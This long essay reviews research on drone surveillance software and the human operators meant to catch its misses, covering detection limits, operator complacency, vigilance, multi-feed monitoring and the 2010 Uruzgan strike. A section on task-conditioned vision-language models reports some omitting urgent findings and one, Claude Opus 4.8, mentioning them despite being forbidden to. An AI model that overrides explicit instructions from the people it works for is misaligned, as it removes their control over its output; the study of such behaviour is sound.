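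*Will artificial intelligence revolutionize aerial surveys?* (Delplanque, Linchant and colleagues, 2024) compared live observers with software-assisted review of photographs taken from the same aircraft over a national park in Ivory Coast. The software-assisted estimates were significantly higher for two small species, kob and warthog, and similar for the larger ones. But the observers reported animals that the researchers could not find in the photographs, some of them probably hidden by vegetation when the camera fired.

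In one search of 190,686 photographs for animals, a person first looked at small crops around the software's detections, and searched a full photograph only if at least one crop contained a real animal. This kept the human work to 111 hours, but if the software missed every animal in a photograph, the reviewer never searched it. Drone overseers could miss threats in the same way if they search only the images in which software has already detected one.

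Most of these comparisons used still images, which people can study for as long as they like, and watching live is harder. In *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers*, people who examined drone images afterward detected more animals than observers in an aircraft did in real time, although earlier comparisons with crewed aircraft had not always found a difference. An operator watching moving video would probably catch fewer of the things the software misses than these still-image results suggest.

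### Which misses a person would probably notice

A watching operator's chance of noticing a threat that the software missed depends heavily on why the software missed it. The table assumes the operator is searching the picture rather than just waiting for alerts.

| Why the software missed the threat | Would the operator probably see it? | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| It covers too few pixels in the video | No, unless it moves | Reasoning |
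| The software shrank the picture | Yes, on a large enough display | Software measured, people not |
| Low light, smoke or dust | Often, until the picture itself is useless | Software measured, people only indirectly |
| It blends into the background | Often not | Both measured, in a few images |
| Something partly covers it | Sometimes, at close range | Both measured, but with different scoring |
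| The software never trained on such things | Yes, if the operator knows it matters | Reasoning |
| A familiar object is behaving dangerously | Yes, if the operator is watching at the time | Reasoning |
| Its score fell below the alert threshold | Often | Software measured, people not |

An operator cannot identify a figure that covers three pixels in the original video, however closely they look. Movement is the main exception, because a person readily notices a speck crossing a field, while a detector that processes each frame separately cannot compare the speck's position between frames. The video of the walker on the trail contained enough detail, but the software discarded it. The operator's display may also discard detail. In a two-by-two grid on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, each video window is at most 960 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of the original footage.

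Software can also miss people who are too close. At 9.3 meters, the tiled setting that did so well at 117.5 meters included the walker among its 16 candidates in only 3.8 percent of frames, probably because its training images showed people from much farther away. An operator would be very unlikely to miss a person 9.3 meters away.

In low light, people seem to have a real advantage over ordinary detectors. Human labelers marked 759 people in the night images where the detector found two. The labelers could study each image at leisure, so an operator would find fewer, but surely more than two. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's simulated darkness also left usable information in the pictures. At the mildest level, one detector still found 45 percent of the people in the high-altitude photographs, while another found none. Adding darkened images to the training helped with simulated darkness, but the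 retrained detector still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night images. Once smoke or darkness has wiped out the picture, both the operator and the software need a thermal camera.

Human viewers fare much worse when contrast is poor. In Venkat and Anjali's footage from 60 meters and higher, a motionless person in earth-colored clothes was among YOLO11n's 16 candidates in at most 7.5 percent of frames. When the same person wore a bright vest, they were among the candidates in up to 100 percent of frames at 90 meters. Nobody tested whether viewers could find the person in this footage. The 12 percent result from the Croatian field suggests that many would have missed the person, and that software may sometimes do better.

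*Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) measured how partial cover affects detection by people and software. It used drone images of actors at five distances from 10 to 90 meters, labeled by how much of each actor was visible. Both people and software did worse as distance and cover increased. The software performed very poorly beyond 10 meters when less than half of a person was visible. Human participants got credit for putting a magnifying circle anywhere over the person, while the software had to draw a fairly accurate box, so their scores are not directly comparable. The participants also knew that every image contained a person, which an operator doesn't know.

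Operators can use this ability only on what they have time to search. Russell Bernal and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 18 seconds to search 2,500 square meters from a height of 30 meters, and that a detector takes under a tenth of a second. If the drone moves on after five seconds, the operator has searched less than a third of that area.

Software can find people no viewer could see in any single frame. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone that combined thermal images from many positions so that the leaves in front of a person blurred away. In 17 field experiments, it found 38 of 42 people hidden by forest, with one false alert. It flew at about 35 meters and one meter per second, so the method suits a slow search of a small area.

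A detector trained only on people will not report an abandoned backpack, a fresh landslide or a boat drifting toward a weir. Gotovac and colleagues expect an experienced searcher to notice useful clues in surroundings the software was not trained on. This is very plausible, because the searcher knows the purpose of the search and can work out how an object might bear on it. But their experiment counted only missing people, so it did not test this. Rescuers who are told to look for people may also overlook other things.

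The detector may identify everything correctly and still give no warning. A car driving toward a crowd is labeled "car", and a man climbing over a substation fence is labeled "person". If the alert rules treat cars and people as normal, the software reports nothing. A rule about speed or forbidden areas could catch these two examples, but somebody has to think of each danger in advance. An operator would probably recognize either one immediately, but dangerous behavior may last only a few seconds, and the operator has to be watching that drone's video then.

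Threats that fall below the alert threshold are probably the easiest for people to recover, because at least some of the evidence is in the image. In Venkat and Anjali's test, a larger model on the ground examined the detector's 16 best crops from each image and raised the share of people reported from 44.9 to 53.7 percent, so the crops clearly contained evidence that the detector had scored too low. A person might well do as well or better with the same crops, but someone would have to show them the candidates the detector rejected.

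These rates come mostly from people who were not trying to avoid the camera. Russell Bernal and colleagues mention suspects hiding from police as one reason a person may be partly covered, and Gotovac and colleagues note that lost children sometimes hide from searchers for fear of punishment, but neither group's tests measured deliberate hiding separately. People who want to stay hidden tend to choose places that are hard to search, so a detection rate measured on lost hikers probably overstates the chance of detecting a fugitive or a military unit. An empty screen is therefore weaker evidence against a threat that has reason to hide, whether the operator or the software did the searching.

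### Vision-language models with a narrow task

A vision-language model, an AI model that takes pictures and text and answers in words, could help with unfamiliar threats because it can describe things that are not on a fixed list of categories. But the instruction it gets can narrow its answers almost as much as a list would. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with written descriptions of chest scans, driving scenes and chest images, but not with drone video.

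In the main test, each scan description mentioned a small lump in the lung and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave the models either an open instruction to report all significant findings or a narrow one to assess the lump in detail. The inattentional gap is the share of urgent findings a model reports under the open instruction minus the share it reports under the narrow one.

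| Model | Scenarios | Urgent findings reported with a narrow instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 24, of which 9 gave usable pairs | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 0–9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 83–96% |

The first four models reported nearly every urgent finding under the open instruction, so their gaps ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. The ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also include a stricter instruction to report only the lump. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, left out the urgent finding every time. Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported the urgent finding even when Shin forbade it to mention anything but the lump.

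The gap was smaller in the driving scenarios, where the hazards were easier to notice. In the image test, Shin added a star or a translucent disc to chest images and asked four of the models to count ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in about half the images. When Shin asked for a description of everything visible, the four models reported the star in 79 to 96 percent of the images.

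One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people in experiments on inattentional blindness also overlook things because they have been given a task, as when viewers counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The comparison is reasonable, but an overseer doesn't need to decide whether it holds. If a model told to count trucks doesn't report a fire, the overseer lacks the same information whether the model failed to detect the fire or treated it as irrelevant.

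The distinction does matter for a remedy, since a model that can report the hazard may only need a broader instruction. But broader instructions can also lead to false reports. When Shin asked for everything unusual in images to which nothing had been added, GPT-4o claimed to find an artificial object in 36 percent of them. None of the four models did so with the rib-counting instruction.

Shin also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check GPT-4o mini's narrow reports for omissions against the original scan descriptions. GPT-4o mini had left out the urgent finding in all 24 scenarios, and the second model restored it each time. In 24 matching scenarios without an urgent finding, the second model raised three false alerts, or 12 percent. The descriptions stated each finding in words, so the second model only had to recognize that it was important. With drone video, it would first have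 to find the threat in the picture, and both models could miss a small, dark or partly covered figure.

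## What operators do when no alarm sounds

Many operators can see the raw feed but rarely search it. Fatigue and boredom are part of the reason, but much of this behavior is a sensible response to software that is usually right.

### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well when none does. Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that frequent false alarms make people slow to act on an alert or lead them to ignore it (the cry-wolf effect), while frequent misses make people check the raw data even when the alarm is silent. Designers usually choose a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms and fewer misses, because they consider misses worse. This should result in low compliance and high reliance.

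Rare threats make checking even less rewarding. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives an example from airport security that applies equally to drones. One bag in 100 contains a threat. The detector recognizes 95 percent of threats and stays silent for 95 percent of harmless bags. Only 16 percent of its alarms are right, but only about one in 1,900 of the bags it passes contains a threat. With the same detector and threat rate, a drone operator who spent ten seconds checking each silent scene would need more than five hours, on average, to come across one missed threat.

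Researchers call it complacency when operators rely on a detector more than is justified. How much reliance is justified depends on the stakes. Five hours of searching is not worthwhile to find an abandoned car, but it may be to find a child lost in the snow.

Checking alerts reveals false alarms but not missed threats, so experience can make an operator increasingly trust that no alarm means no threat, even if the software misses many.

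### Experiments with unreliable alarms

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments in a drone simulator, with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. The participants flew a drone along a series of legs, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems for failures, with an automated aid to warn them. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks. People who expected the aid to miss failures apparently watched the systems themselves and had less attention for the other tasks.

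Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to see where pilots' attention went. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One had no aid, and another had an aid that correctly announced every system failure. The other two had aids that the researchers rated 60 percent reliable. Over ten failures, one of these aids raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other raised one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect. They also searched the camera picture for small camouflaged targets, a task that none of the aids helped with.

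| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the camera picture | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| System failures found while busy with a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

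The first three rows cover quiet periods. The delay runs from the alert, or from the failure itself for pilots without an aid.

Pilots with the perfect aid looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots without one. This aid never missed, so their reliance was reasonable, but the experiment therefore didn't test how they would have coped with a first miss.

One of the two harms in the results was that pilots overlooked system failures, which the aid was supposed to prevent. In quiet periods every group found every failure, including those the aid had missed, so pilots with time to look could make up for its misses. However, they had 30 seconds to notice each failure, which is longer than many threats stay in a drone's picture. In busy periods, pilots with either unreliable aid did worse than pilots with no aid. The aid prone to false alarms missed only one failure in ten, so its users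 must have overlooked some failures that it had signalled.

Pilots with the miss-prone aid also did worse at finding targets on the ground. They spent more time looking at the gauges and less at the camera picture, and they found 61 percent of the camouflaged targets, compared with 89 percent for pilots without an aid. This difference is only suggestive, because each group had about ten pilots and the variation between groups did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

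Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people whose aid raised false alarms but never missed a failure still checked the gauge when the aid was silent, so false alarms affect more than compliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Each did 80 scored trials, half of which included a failure. One group's aid raised 32 false alarms and missed nothing. Another group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures and raised no false alarms. The remaining groups had a perfect aid or none.

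Students with the false-alarm aid controlled the joystick less accurately even while the aid was silent. Their average error was 243, compared with no more than 131 among students with a perfect aid or none. They were evidently checking the gauge, although the experimenters had told them which kind of mistake the aid would make. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole aid as unreliable. This distrust might help in surveillance, since an operator who doubts the software has a reason to search the raw feed. But in this experiment the extra checks came with worse joystick control and could not find anything that the aid had missed.

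Students with the miss-prone aid found about 95 percent of the failures it missed. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people can correct silent misses, but the conditions were very favorable. The students knew that their aid tended to miss failures, and 44 percent of its silences were wrong. After every trial the screen also flashed green or red to show whether their answer was right, whereas a surveillance operator may not learn of a miss for months, if ever.

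Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. Wickens and Colcombe later found the opposite in experiments with a display that warned student pilots of nearby aircraft. An alert with four times as many false alarms as misses slowed the pilots' responses, but it improved their accuracy and their flying compared with an alert with equal numbers of each. The share of alerts that were false may explain the disagreement, since it was 44 percent for the false-alarm aid in the joystick experiment and 28 percent for the aircraft alert. A surveillance program that lowers its alert threshold should therefore find out what share of the resulting alerts are false, because false alarms may do serious harm only when that share is large.

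### Reliability figures and experience

Telling operators how reliable a detector is might help them decide when to check. Du and colleagues tested this with 60 university students in a simulated surveillance task. The students used a joystick to keep a swarm of drones level and looked for a person in four photographs, which changed every ten seconds. The two tasks had separate displays, and the students could see only one at a time. A simulated detector announced "Danger" if it found someone and otherwise stayed silent. Each student did 50 trials with a detector that was right 74 percent of the time and 50 with one that was right 90 percent of the time.

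Each student received one of three kinds of information. Some learned the detector's overall accuracy. Others learned its predictive values, meaning how often an alert was right and how often silence was right. The rest learned the share of threats it detected and the share of harmless scenes in which it stayed silent.

| Information given | Silences left unchecked, 74% detector | Silences left unchecked, 90% detector | Student's accuracy, 74% detector | Student's accuracy, 90% detector |
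|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Detection and correct-silence rates | 38% | 60% | 85% | 90% |

All three groups checked less with the better detector. Students who knew the predictive values checked least, since they knew that silence was right 92 or 97 percent of the time. Du and colleagues consider this the most appropriate behavior because the share of silences these students left unchecked came close to those percentages.

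That standard is questionable. If 8 percent of silences are wrong, checking a random 8 percent of them finds only about 8 percent of the missed threats, because nothing distinguishes the wrong silences from the right ones. A better rule compares the value of a check with the value of spending that time on something else. In this game a detected threat earned at most five points, so with the 74 percent detector, checking a silent scene was worth less than 0.4 points on average. Ten seconds of good joystick control earned up to ten points. Leaving silences unchecked could well have been the best strategy in the game, but it might be a terrible one for a crew looking for an air defense launcher.

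With the 74 percent detector, the students were 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the detector alone. Most of this gain came from rejecting false alarms, because the detector made 11 false alarms and only two misses in 50 trials. With the 90 percent detector, the students were about as accurate as the detector alone.

Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* examined how reliance changes with experience in a similar experiment with 41 students. The students received no information about the detector's reliability. Over 100 trials, the detector missed 11 of 32 threats, and a threat was present in about one in six of the trials in which no alarm sounded.

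| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Silences left unchecked, on average | 44% | 65% |
| Students who left over 90% of silences unchecked | 8 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Students who checked nearly every silence | 9 of 41 | 6 of 41 |
| Joystick score | 156 | 202 |
| Detection score | 102 | 99 |

Almost half the students had nearly stopped checking for threats when no alarm sounded within 100 trials, although the detector missed a third of the threats and the program gave feedback after each trial. Their detection score hardly changed, while their joystick score rose by 29 percent. Copying the detector would have earned at most 100 detection points per 25 trials on average, so the students ended up detecting threats about as well as the detector.

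On average, the students left 65 percent of the silences unchecked, but many had gone to an extreme by the end, and only 15 of the 41 were in between. An agency that knows only its operators' average rate of checking could easily overlook that some never check at all.

### Simulated aids and real operators

The researchers simulated all of these aids and programmed their errors. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly do the same. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), participants in virtual reality saw the landscape from a drone and judged whether objects on the ground were targets. A simulated AI marked each object red for a target or blue for anything else. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) used much the same task, with one version of the aid programmed to be right 78 percent of the time. Because these aids marked every object, the experiments tested how people respond to wrong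 labels, but not whether they would find an unmarked object.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features, before and after receiving a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. Here too, participants received a recommendation in every case. None of these experiments combined trained drone operators, current detection software and threats that the software had missed.

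Operators using real detectors could be better or worse than the participants in these experiments at finding what the software misses. A simulated aid misses events at random, so the missed ones are as easy to see as the others, whereas the threats a real detector misses are often hard for people to see too. But a trained crew can learn that its software fails at dusk and search harder then, while the participants had no such pattern to learn. Professional operators also know that people can die if they miss a threat. That might make them check more than students playing for points, but they have to keep checking for much longer.

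### Long watches and rare threats

People often become worse at watching for occasional events the longer they watch. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement, and in laboratory tests most of it usually occurs in the first 20 to 30 minutes. A two-hour simulation with 131 psychology students tested whether it also affects people who supervise several drones and switch between tasks.

Each student supervised four drones and handled about two tasks a minute. In the harder of two picture tasks, the student looked at a photograph of several tanks. Friendly and hostile tanks differed slightly in proportions and barrel length. Software put red boxes around the tanks it classified as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to approve or reject its recommendation. The software was right in 60 percent of cases for half the students and in about 87 percent for the rest.

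With the less reliable software, the students' accuracy on the tank task held up for the first 45 minutes and then declined for an hour. The drop between the first and seventh 15-minute periods had an effect size of 1.99, where 0.8 counts as large. Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see the drones nearing the end of their routes and made a final effort. With the more reliable software, accuracy declined less and for a shorter time. Performance on an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, showed little lasting decline in the second hour.

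Too much work is an unlikely explanation, because the students rated their workload at only 32 to 40 out of 100. They reported feeling much less engaged by the end, and after 45 minutes they let more pictures expire without opening them. The researchers had expected tired students to agree with the software more often, but on the tank task they agreed with it less as time went on, even when it was usually right. Fatigue apparently weakened both their own judgment and their use of the software's advice.

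The system told the students whenever a picture needed attention, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty of finding something without an alert. Two hours is also short compared with the ten hours a day that the Ukrainian crew near Chasiv Yar spent at their screens.

In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. Signal detection theory provides another reason. As threats become rarer, a larger share of suspicious-looking scenes are harmless, so an operator who wants to make as few errors as possible needs stronger evidence before reporting a threat. If this operator has a sensitivity of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, they will find 84 percent of threats when half of the scenes contain one, 72 percent when 30 percent do, and only 10 percent when 1 percent do.

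When only 1 percent of scenes contain a threat, operators who consider a miss 99 times worse than a false alarm would still find 84 percent of the threats. They would also have to report 16 percent of the harmless scenes, and few commanders would tolerate that many false alarms for long.

The detection rates in the experiments on silent alarms are probably higher than operators would achieve on routine patrols, because threats were far more frequent in the experiments than in most surveillance. Dixon and colleagues put a failure in half of their trials, and Du and colleagues put a threat in 30 percent. Their participants had good reason to expect something at any moment, unlike an operator who has watched an empty border for a week.

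### Watching several feeds

An operator with several drones can miss a threat simply by watching another feed when it appears. Imagine an operator who cycles through N feeds and watches each for t seconds. A threat is visible on one of them for D seconds, starting at a random time. The operator has it on screen at some point if it starts while that feed is showing or less than D seconds before. These starting times span D + t seconds of a cycle that lasts Nt seconds, so the probability is

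(D + t) / (Nt)

up to a maximum of 1. With eight feeds, ten seconds on each and a threat that is visible for 20 seconds, this gives 30/80, or 37.5 percent.

| Number of feeds | Chance that a 20-second threat is on screen at some point | Average time on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 s |
| 2 | 100% | 10 s |
| 4 | 75% | 5 s |
| 8 | 37.5% | 2.5 s |
| 15 | 20% | 1.3 s |

The averages in the last column include threats that never appear on screen. Switching faster doesn't change these averages. If the operator watches each of eight feeds for five seconds instead of ten, the chance of having the threat on screen rises to 62.5 percent, but each look is shorter. An operator who needs s seconds of continuous viewing to recognize a threat has a chance of (D + t − 2s) / (Nt) of recognizing it, as long as s is no longer than t or D. If recognition takes three seconds, the chance is 30 percent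 with ten-second looks, 47.5 percent with five-second looks, and zero with two-second looks.

Three seconds may be optimistic, since Russell Bernal and colleagues estimated that searching one patch of ground takes 18 seconds. Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009), in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, point out that following several videos also requires memory. An operator with eight feeds returns to each scene after 70 seconds and has to remember what it looked like to notice a change.

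The formula assumes a regular cycle, which alerts would disrupt. If an operator spends a minute on an incident that one drone reported, a threat that is visible for only 20 seconds on another feed will be gone before the operator looks there if it appears in the first 40 seconds. Showing all the feeds at once helps somewhat, because people can notice movement at the edge of their vision, but they can still examine only one picture closely at a time.

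*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, November 2026) measured how people cope with several drones when alerts run out. In the experiment, 114 people supervised four simulated delivery drones. The display had 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, and did not use color to show which values had become dangerous. Each 17-second scene contained three or four problems. A briefing had told participants about some of them, and a voice assistant announced problems as they occurred.

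One version of the assistant described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. After that it could only beep. The other version shortened its messages when the briefing had already given participants part of the information, which left time for later problems.

| | Full announcements | Shorter announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Late problems announced | 0 of 332 | 83.2% of 333 |
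| Late problems participants caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| All problems participants caught | 78.5% | 85.8% |

Both groups could see the same numbers for the same length of time, but without an announcement, participants missed more than half of the late problems. The 47.3 percent they caught overstates how well they monitored unaided, because the briefings had covered some of these problems. In scenes where the briefing had covered few problems, the gap between the two groups grew from 42 to 63 percentage points. Reading numbers is different from searching video, but the experiment clearly shows that having the raw data on screen helps people find problems much less than knowing where to look.

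Earlier results fit this pattern. In work by Porat and colleagues, operators could supervise far fewer drones when they also had to manage the mission and the camera. In Elfar and colleagues' hijacking experiment, the number of drones made no significant difference, but participants always received a notice identifying the drone to examine.

Engineers can automate the flying of far larger teams. According to *GURU* (2026), DARPA has demonstrated one commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including trials without communications or satellite navigation. In another program, DARPA considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. If one person cycled through 250 feeds at ten seconds each, a 20-second threat would have a 1.2 percent chance of appearing on screen. The supervisor of a team that size depends almost entirely on the software's reports.

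### Freed attention and total detection

Supporters of automation can reply that the number of threats found matters more than who finds them. Software that watches every feed continuously may find enough threats to make up for the operator searching less. It may also free the operator from routine work, leaving more attention for difficult cases.

The first part of this reply is strong. In this example, the threat again lasts 20 seconds and the operator spends ten seconds on each feed. Operators are assumed to recognize 66 percent of the threats that appear on their screen. That was the rate for unaided viewers in Gotovac and colleagues' rescue experiment, and it is probably too high for live video. The example also has software that reports 90 percent of threats, and an operator who accepts all its correct alerts and finds the threats it missed as easily as any others.

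| Arrangement for one operator | Silent misses found | All threats found |
|---|---|---|
| One feed, no software | Not applicable | 66% |
| Eight feeds, no software | Not applicable | 25% |
| One feed with software | 66% | 97% |
| Eight feeds with software | 25% | 92% |

A department that adds the software and moves each operator from one feed to eight would find 92 percent of threats, up from 66 percent. But its operators would find only 25 percent of the silent misses, compared with 66 percent if each still watched one feed. The department can therefore find more threats overall while its operators become a much weaker safeguard against the software's failures. Operators who rarely search may also lose some of their skill over time, which would weaken the safeguard further.

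Experiments support the claim about total detection when the aid finds things that people would otherwise miss. Das and colleagues' participants caught more problems overall when the assistant announced the late ones. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) found that an aid for detecting military targets in a drone simulator helped even when it was only 60 percent reliable. Schuler and Yang cite a common rule of thumb that an aid may not be worth using if it is right less than 70 percent of the time. The targets in the simulator were very hard to find, which probably explains why even a poor aid was useful. Directing people's attention toward an aid prone to false alarms made the combined performance worse.

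There is much less evidence that operators will use their freed attention to search the raw feed. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants reported a lower workload when an AI assistant helped them with a simulated triage task. A lower workload gives operators time to search more, but they may use it for something else. Schuler and Yang's students put their freed time into the joystick task, where it earned them more points. In Wickens and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, the pilots with the perfect aid looked at the camera picture for 58.7 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, but they found no more of the camouflaged targets than pilots without an aid.

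People seem to act on additional evidence when they have it as they decide. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, asked 33 participants to supervise a simulated ground vehicle while a drone flew ahead of it and filmed the route. When the drone's view conflicted with the vehicle's own sensor data, participants were more likely to take manual control, and they did not take significantly longer to decide. The conflict gave them a specific reason to doubt the automation, which an operator does not have when no alarm sounds.

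## Second observers, other sensors and reports from the ground

A screen that shows no alerts gives an operator no reason to look again, but another person or sensor might. How much information either adds depends on which of the drone's failures it shares. If cloud hides a street from the camera, nobody watching the video can see the street, but a resident still can.

### Four degrees of separation

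| Source | Failures it shares with the drone's system | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A second person watching the same video | Camera direction, resolution, weather, compression, lost link | Seconds to minutes live, hours for a later review |
| An analyst with older imagery | Anything that spoils today's picture, since the analyst needs it for comparison | Little, but the older picture may be hours or years out of date |
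| Another drone or a radar | Camouflage and bad weather if the sensors are similar, and often the tip that decided where to look | Seconds if it is already there, otherwise its flight time |
| A person at the scene | Hardly any technical ones, but perhaps the same rumor | Minutes if someone can reach them, otherwise hours or days |

A second viewer can catch what the software did not mark and what the operator overlooked. People differ a lot in what they miss, as the four people who searched the elephant photographs did. A second viewer probably adds most when nobody has told them what the first one concluded. But they still see only what the drone sends, so overseers need other sources, starting with older imagery, for evidence that the drone's system could not have withheld.

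An overseer can tell that a mound of earth is new by comparing the current image with an older one, which is impossible with a single image. But an older image won't help the overseer find a truck that arrived this morning in a place the camera has not covered today.

A second aircraft may have a view under the open side of a net, and radar works through cloud. But if the second aircraft runs the same detection software, it will probably miss many of the same vehicles. Commanders also tend to send it where the first has already found something interesting, so it may add little about places nobody has looked at.

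A person at the scene can see indoors, ask questions and recognize a neighbor. One telephone call settled the St. Louis search. But witnesses can lie or panic, and their reports have to reach the operator. If the drone relays the pilot's radio calls, a lost link may cut off both the witness's reports and the video.

### How Ukrainian crews combine their sources

The Ukrainian crews who compare the live video with their previous flight, and whose software highlights possible vehicles, also get help from their command post. The manager of TAF Industries' Babka reconnaissance drone project told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that command post staff receive the same video and also note changes. If a tired operator has missed something, analysts rewatch the recording and check it against other intelligence.

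The crew, the software and the analysts each make up for a different weakness. The crew can recognize a fresh trench that has no familiar outline, but they get tired. The software does not tire, and it may detect a vehicle that has stood in the same place since before the crew's first flight, which comparing flights would not reveal. The analysts can replay the footage, and only they can draw on evidence from sources other than a drone's camera, so only they could learn of a launcher outside the camera's view.

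Algorithms also search video collected from many aircraft for patterns such as the movement of columns and supplies. This search could reveal patterns that no single flight shows, but it takes too long to help an operator who must decide immediately.

This account of how customers work comes from the manufacturer, TAF, which has an interest in presenting the arrangement favorably. The division of work is plausible, but TAF gave no figures for how often the analysts or the software find something the crew missed.

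### The Uruzgan strike, February 2010

On February 21, 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed up to 23 civilians. The commander of a U.S. Special Forces team in the village of Khod believed insurgents in the vehicles were circling around to attack. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. Detection software played no important part in this strike or in the later one in Kabul, so the two strikes are evidence only about how people use shared and separate sources.

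The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) describes a commander who was seven miles from a group of vehicles and could not see them. A Predator crew in Nevada tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours. Analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida and typed their observations to the crew. The crew's pilot spoke by radio to an air controller who was with the commander, but the screeners could not contact the controller directly.

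*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's account on Geographical Imaginations, draws on the investigation file to follow these messages minute by minute. The Florida unit doubled the number of people at every position when it saw how many vehicles and passengers it had to follow. The extra people watched the same picture, which showed no wider an area than before.

At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator didn't believe it. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles, then told the controller about two "possible" children. The word "possible" does not appear in the messages a sergeant later read to the investigators, although the sergeant maintained that all such reports had been tentative. Two hours later the crew described the children as early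 teens, and the screeners reduced their count to one adolescent. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The vehicles had turned west by then, away from the village. At about 7:10 the screeners wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be circling around the troops. The pilot never passed this on. When asked about it afterward, the pilot said that the safest course for the troops was to keep treating the vehicles as a possible threat.

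The screeners corrected some of the crew's errors, but they also missed the women among the passengers. They reported 21 men, two possible children and no women. One of the passengers later said that men and women had both got out to pray at dawn, and the wounded included a woman. The crew had watched that stop and seized on the praying as a sign of the Taliban, but apparently had not recognized the women either.

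The clearest objection came from the Special Forces operations center in Kandahar. Its lawyer, Brad Cowan, arrived shortly after 8 a.m., read the chat messages, watched the video and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. The answer was 12.8 km, more than twice as far as when the drone first found them. Cowan saw no sign of hostile intent and reasoned that anyone who looked like a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. The center decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles.

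The ground commander knew nothing of this plan. An officer at the center thought the team had switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach the commander, the center would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew, have the pilot relay it by radio, and wait for the commander to turn on a satellite phone. The commander claimed to have told the center that the helicopters were about to attack, but the investigators found no record of the message.

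More video did not necessarily help. A colonel at a higher headquarters looked at the same feed without consulting a map and concluded that the vehicles were approaching Khod, although a symbol in the corner of the picture showed that they were not.

The commander also had evidence from sources other than the drone, and it strengthened the mistake. Intercepted radio conversations described insurgents gathering to attack, and Afghan soldiers with local knowledge said that vehicles traveling there at night were bringing reinforcements. The conversations may well have been genuine, since insurgents were exchanging fire with a checkpoint farther south. But the commander could not confirm that any of the speakers were in the three vehicles, so the intercepts, although independent of the camera, may have had nothing to do with the vehicles it showed.

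The official investigation blamed the drone crew for ignoring or playing down contrary information, and the command posts for failing to analyze the situation. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) argues instead that the people involved had already settled on a strike and checked the evidence for the conditions that would make it lawful: weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movements. On this account, they dismissed signs of women and children because those signs stood in the way of a strike. If all the viewers were looking for the same few things, this would explain why extra viewers made so little difference. However, Cowan also applied legal tests and reached the opposite conclusion. Cowan had not spent the night listening to the crew's interpretation, which probably mattered.

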